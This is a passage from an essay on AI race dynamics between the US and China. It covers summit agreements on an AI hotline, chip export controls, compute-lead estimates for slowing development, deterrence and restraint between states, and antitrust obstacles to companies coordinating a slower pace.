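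InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House's list of results from the September summit mentions American concerns about rare earth shortages, but separately from AI. The same list includes better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Governments often settle unrelated matters at the same summit, so the shared list is weak evidence that China or the United States traded supplies for the AI hotline.

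The November summit is more informative. On 16 November, Washington issued its rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

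A new restriction on supplies evidently did not prevent a modest agreement about safety. A shared danger may be enough for such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, but they set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

Bessent cited shared risks and the danger of misunderstanding as the reasons for the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging these methods could make development safer without slowing it.

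Trade probably influenced China's approach to the summit as a whole. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that good relations with Trump are its best option. On this account, dependence on American chips gave Beijing a reason to keep talking. But China wanted the talks to protect its access to chips, which would help its developers go faster.

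### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety but also wants to keep advanced chips from it. According to thezvi, he supports three American bills that would tighten chip controls. The reasoning is that the United States can take more care if China can't use the time to catch up.

Parrack, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and thinks this advantage matters more than its research lead of a few months. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for research. An American developer could match that with 0.5 of America's 9 units. That would leave the United States with 8.5 units and China with 0.5, so the United States could run 17 times as much AI as China for other purposes, or use some of the difference for safety.

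Parrack adds that a slower pace may lose developers less time than it seems to, since accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. If China can steal or distil the best models, racing ahead brings the United States little lasting advantage.

Individual American companies have a smaller advantage than the country as a whole, because its computing power is spread over several competitors. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. In Rhodium Group's least favourable scenario, the ratio between the two countries' computing power falls to 3 by 2030. If the ratio between companies shrank in proportion, it would fall to about 1.2, and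 the American company's research would be less than 10% faster. It could then hardly slow down without losing its lead, unless American companies pooled their chips.

Supporters of shared supply chains expect trade to restrain both countries because each would have something to lose. Parrack argues that more chip sales to China would reduce the advantage that leaves room for caution. People on both sides of this debate can want a safer pace and still disagree about chip sales.

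Chinese officials and analysts object that the United States can't ask for cooperation while it adds restrictions. In the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization calls trade an "anchor" for relations and wants Washington to address the problems its new rules have caused. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the remote-access rule.

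This objection has some force against Parrack's plan. He suggests that the United States could use twice as much computing power for research as China, increase its lead and still have plenty left for safety. If the Chinese government expected this, it would have little reason to slow down as well and more reason to make its own chips. However, the plan depends on the chip controls holding rather than on China's agreement.

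A slower pace also requires a government that wants to use its advantage this way. Trump had the nine-to-one advantage in September and gave America's lead as a reason not to slow down. Parrack's estimate is evidence that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, but not that it will choose to.

### Promises and threats between states

A country that gets far ahead in AI may frighten others even if it develops the technology carefully. In the worst case, an adversary might attack to stop it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country could promise this without slowing down or selling anyone chips, because the promise is about how it would use AI.

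The obvious method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. For example, a president might make a public commitment so that voters and allies would punish a later government for abandoning it. Patell and Guest argue, however, that powerful AI could make the gains from breaking the promise so large that a penalty which seems huge today would hardly matter. They add that a country's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts the existing ones.

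Both problems also weaken trade as a source of restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose trade worth 100 by turning on China. That loss would deter it if it stood to gain 50, but not if much more powerful AI raised the gain to 1,000. In the inequality for restraint, G would have grown far faster than the value of the relationship. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would find today's trade less reassuring than its value suggests.

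Patell and Guest think promises could still help in less extreme cases. China may doubt that AI can give anyone such a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that it would last. American promises would then only have to make an attack look like the worse option. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals. These would be more convincing than promises but harder to design.

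Others expect states to rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

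Such threats could slow development even between countries that don't trade. But for them to work, a rival has to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it, and the target has to know what would provoke an attack. Data centres are easy to see from above, but a better training method may remain secret until the model is finished. A government could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, and its response might start a war. Analysts differ greatly on how likely preventive attacks are, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

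Interdependence could give countries a milder way to slow a rival's AI project. A country that could delay the project by withholding minerals or chips might not need to attack a data centre. But the rival would start looking for other suppliers after the first cutoff, and the country would be giving up restraint over supplies to force a slower pace.

### Competition law

American companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A promise by several developers to delay their next models could look like such an agreement. It would also let them keep charging high prices for their existing models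 without competition from better ones.

Safety isn't a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be unreasonable because it might lead to unsafe engineering. In 1969, the US government had sued the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. An agreement among AI developers might hold back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but a court would have to judge which it was.

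Companies can cooperate on safety with less legal risk if each remains free to decide how fast to work. Sharing warnings about attacks or agreeing on how to test models is usually easier to defend legally than a joint limit on training. The White House accord mostly avoids such limits, calling instead for audits and common standards. In Gan's model, however, the race slows because of a common limit on research, the measure companies would find hardest to agree on legally.

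Supply ties add to the suspicion. If Google agreed with Anthropic to delay new models, regulators who knew of their commercial ties might reasonably ask whether they were protecting the public or their profits. The same ties would give Google and Anthropic plenty of ways to enforce a private agreement, for example by delaying chips for a developer that moved too fast.

A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It would also bind competitors who refused to join a voluntary agreement. In Gan's model, if one company adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would if a rule applied to every company.
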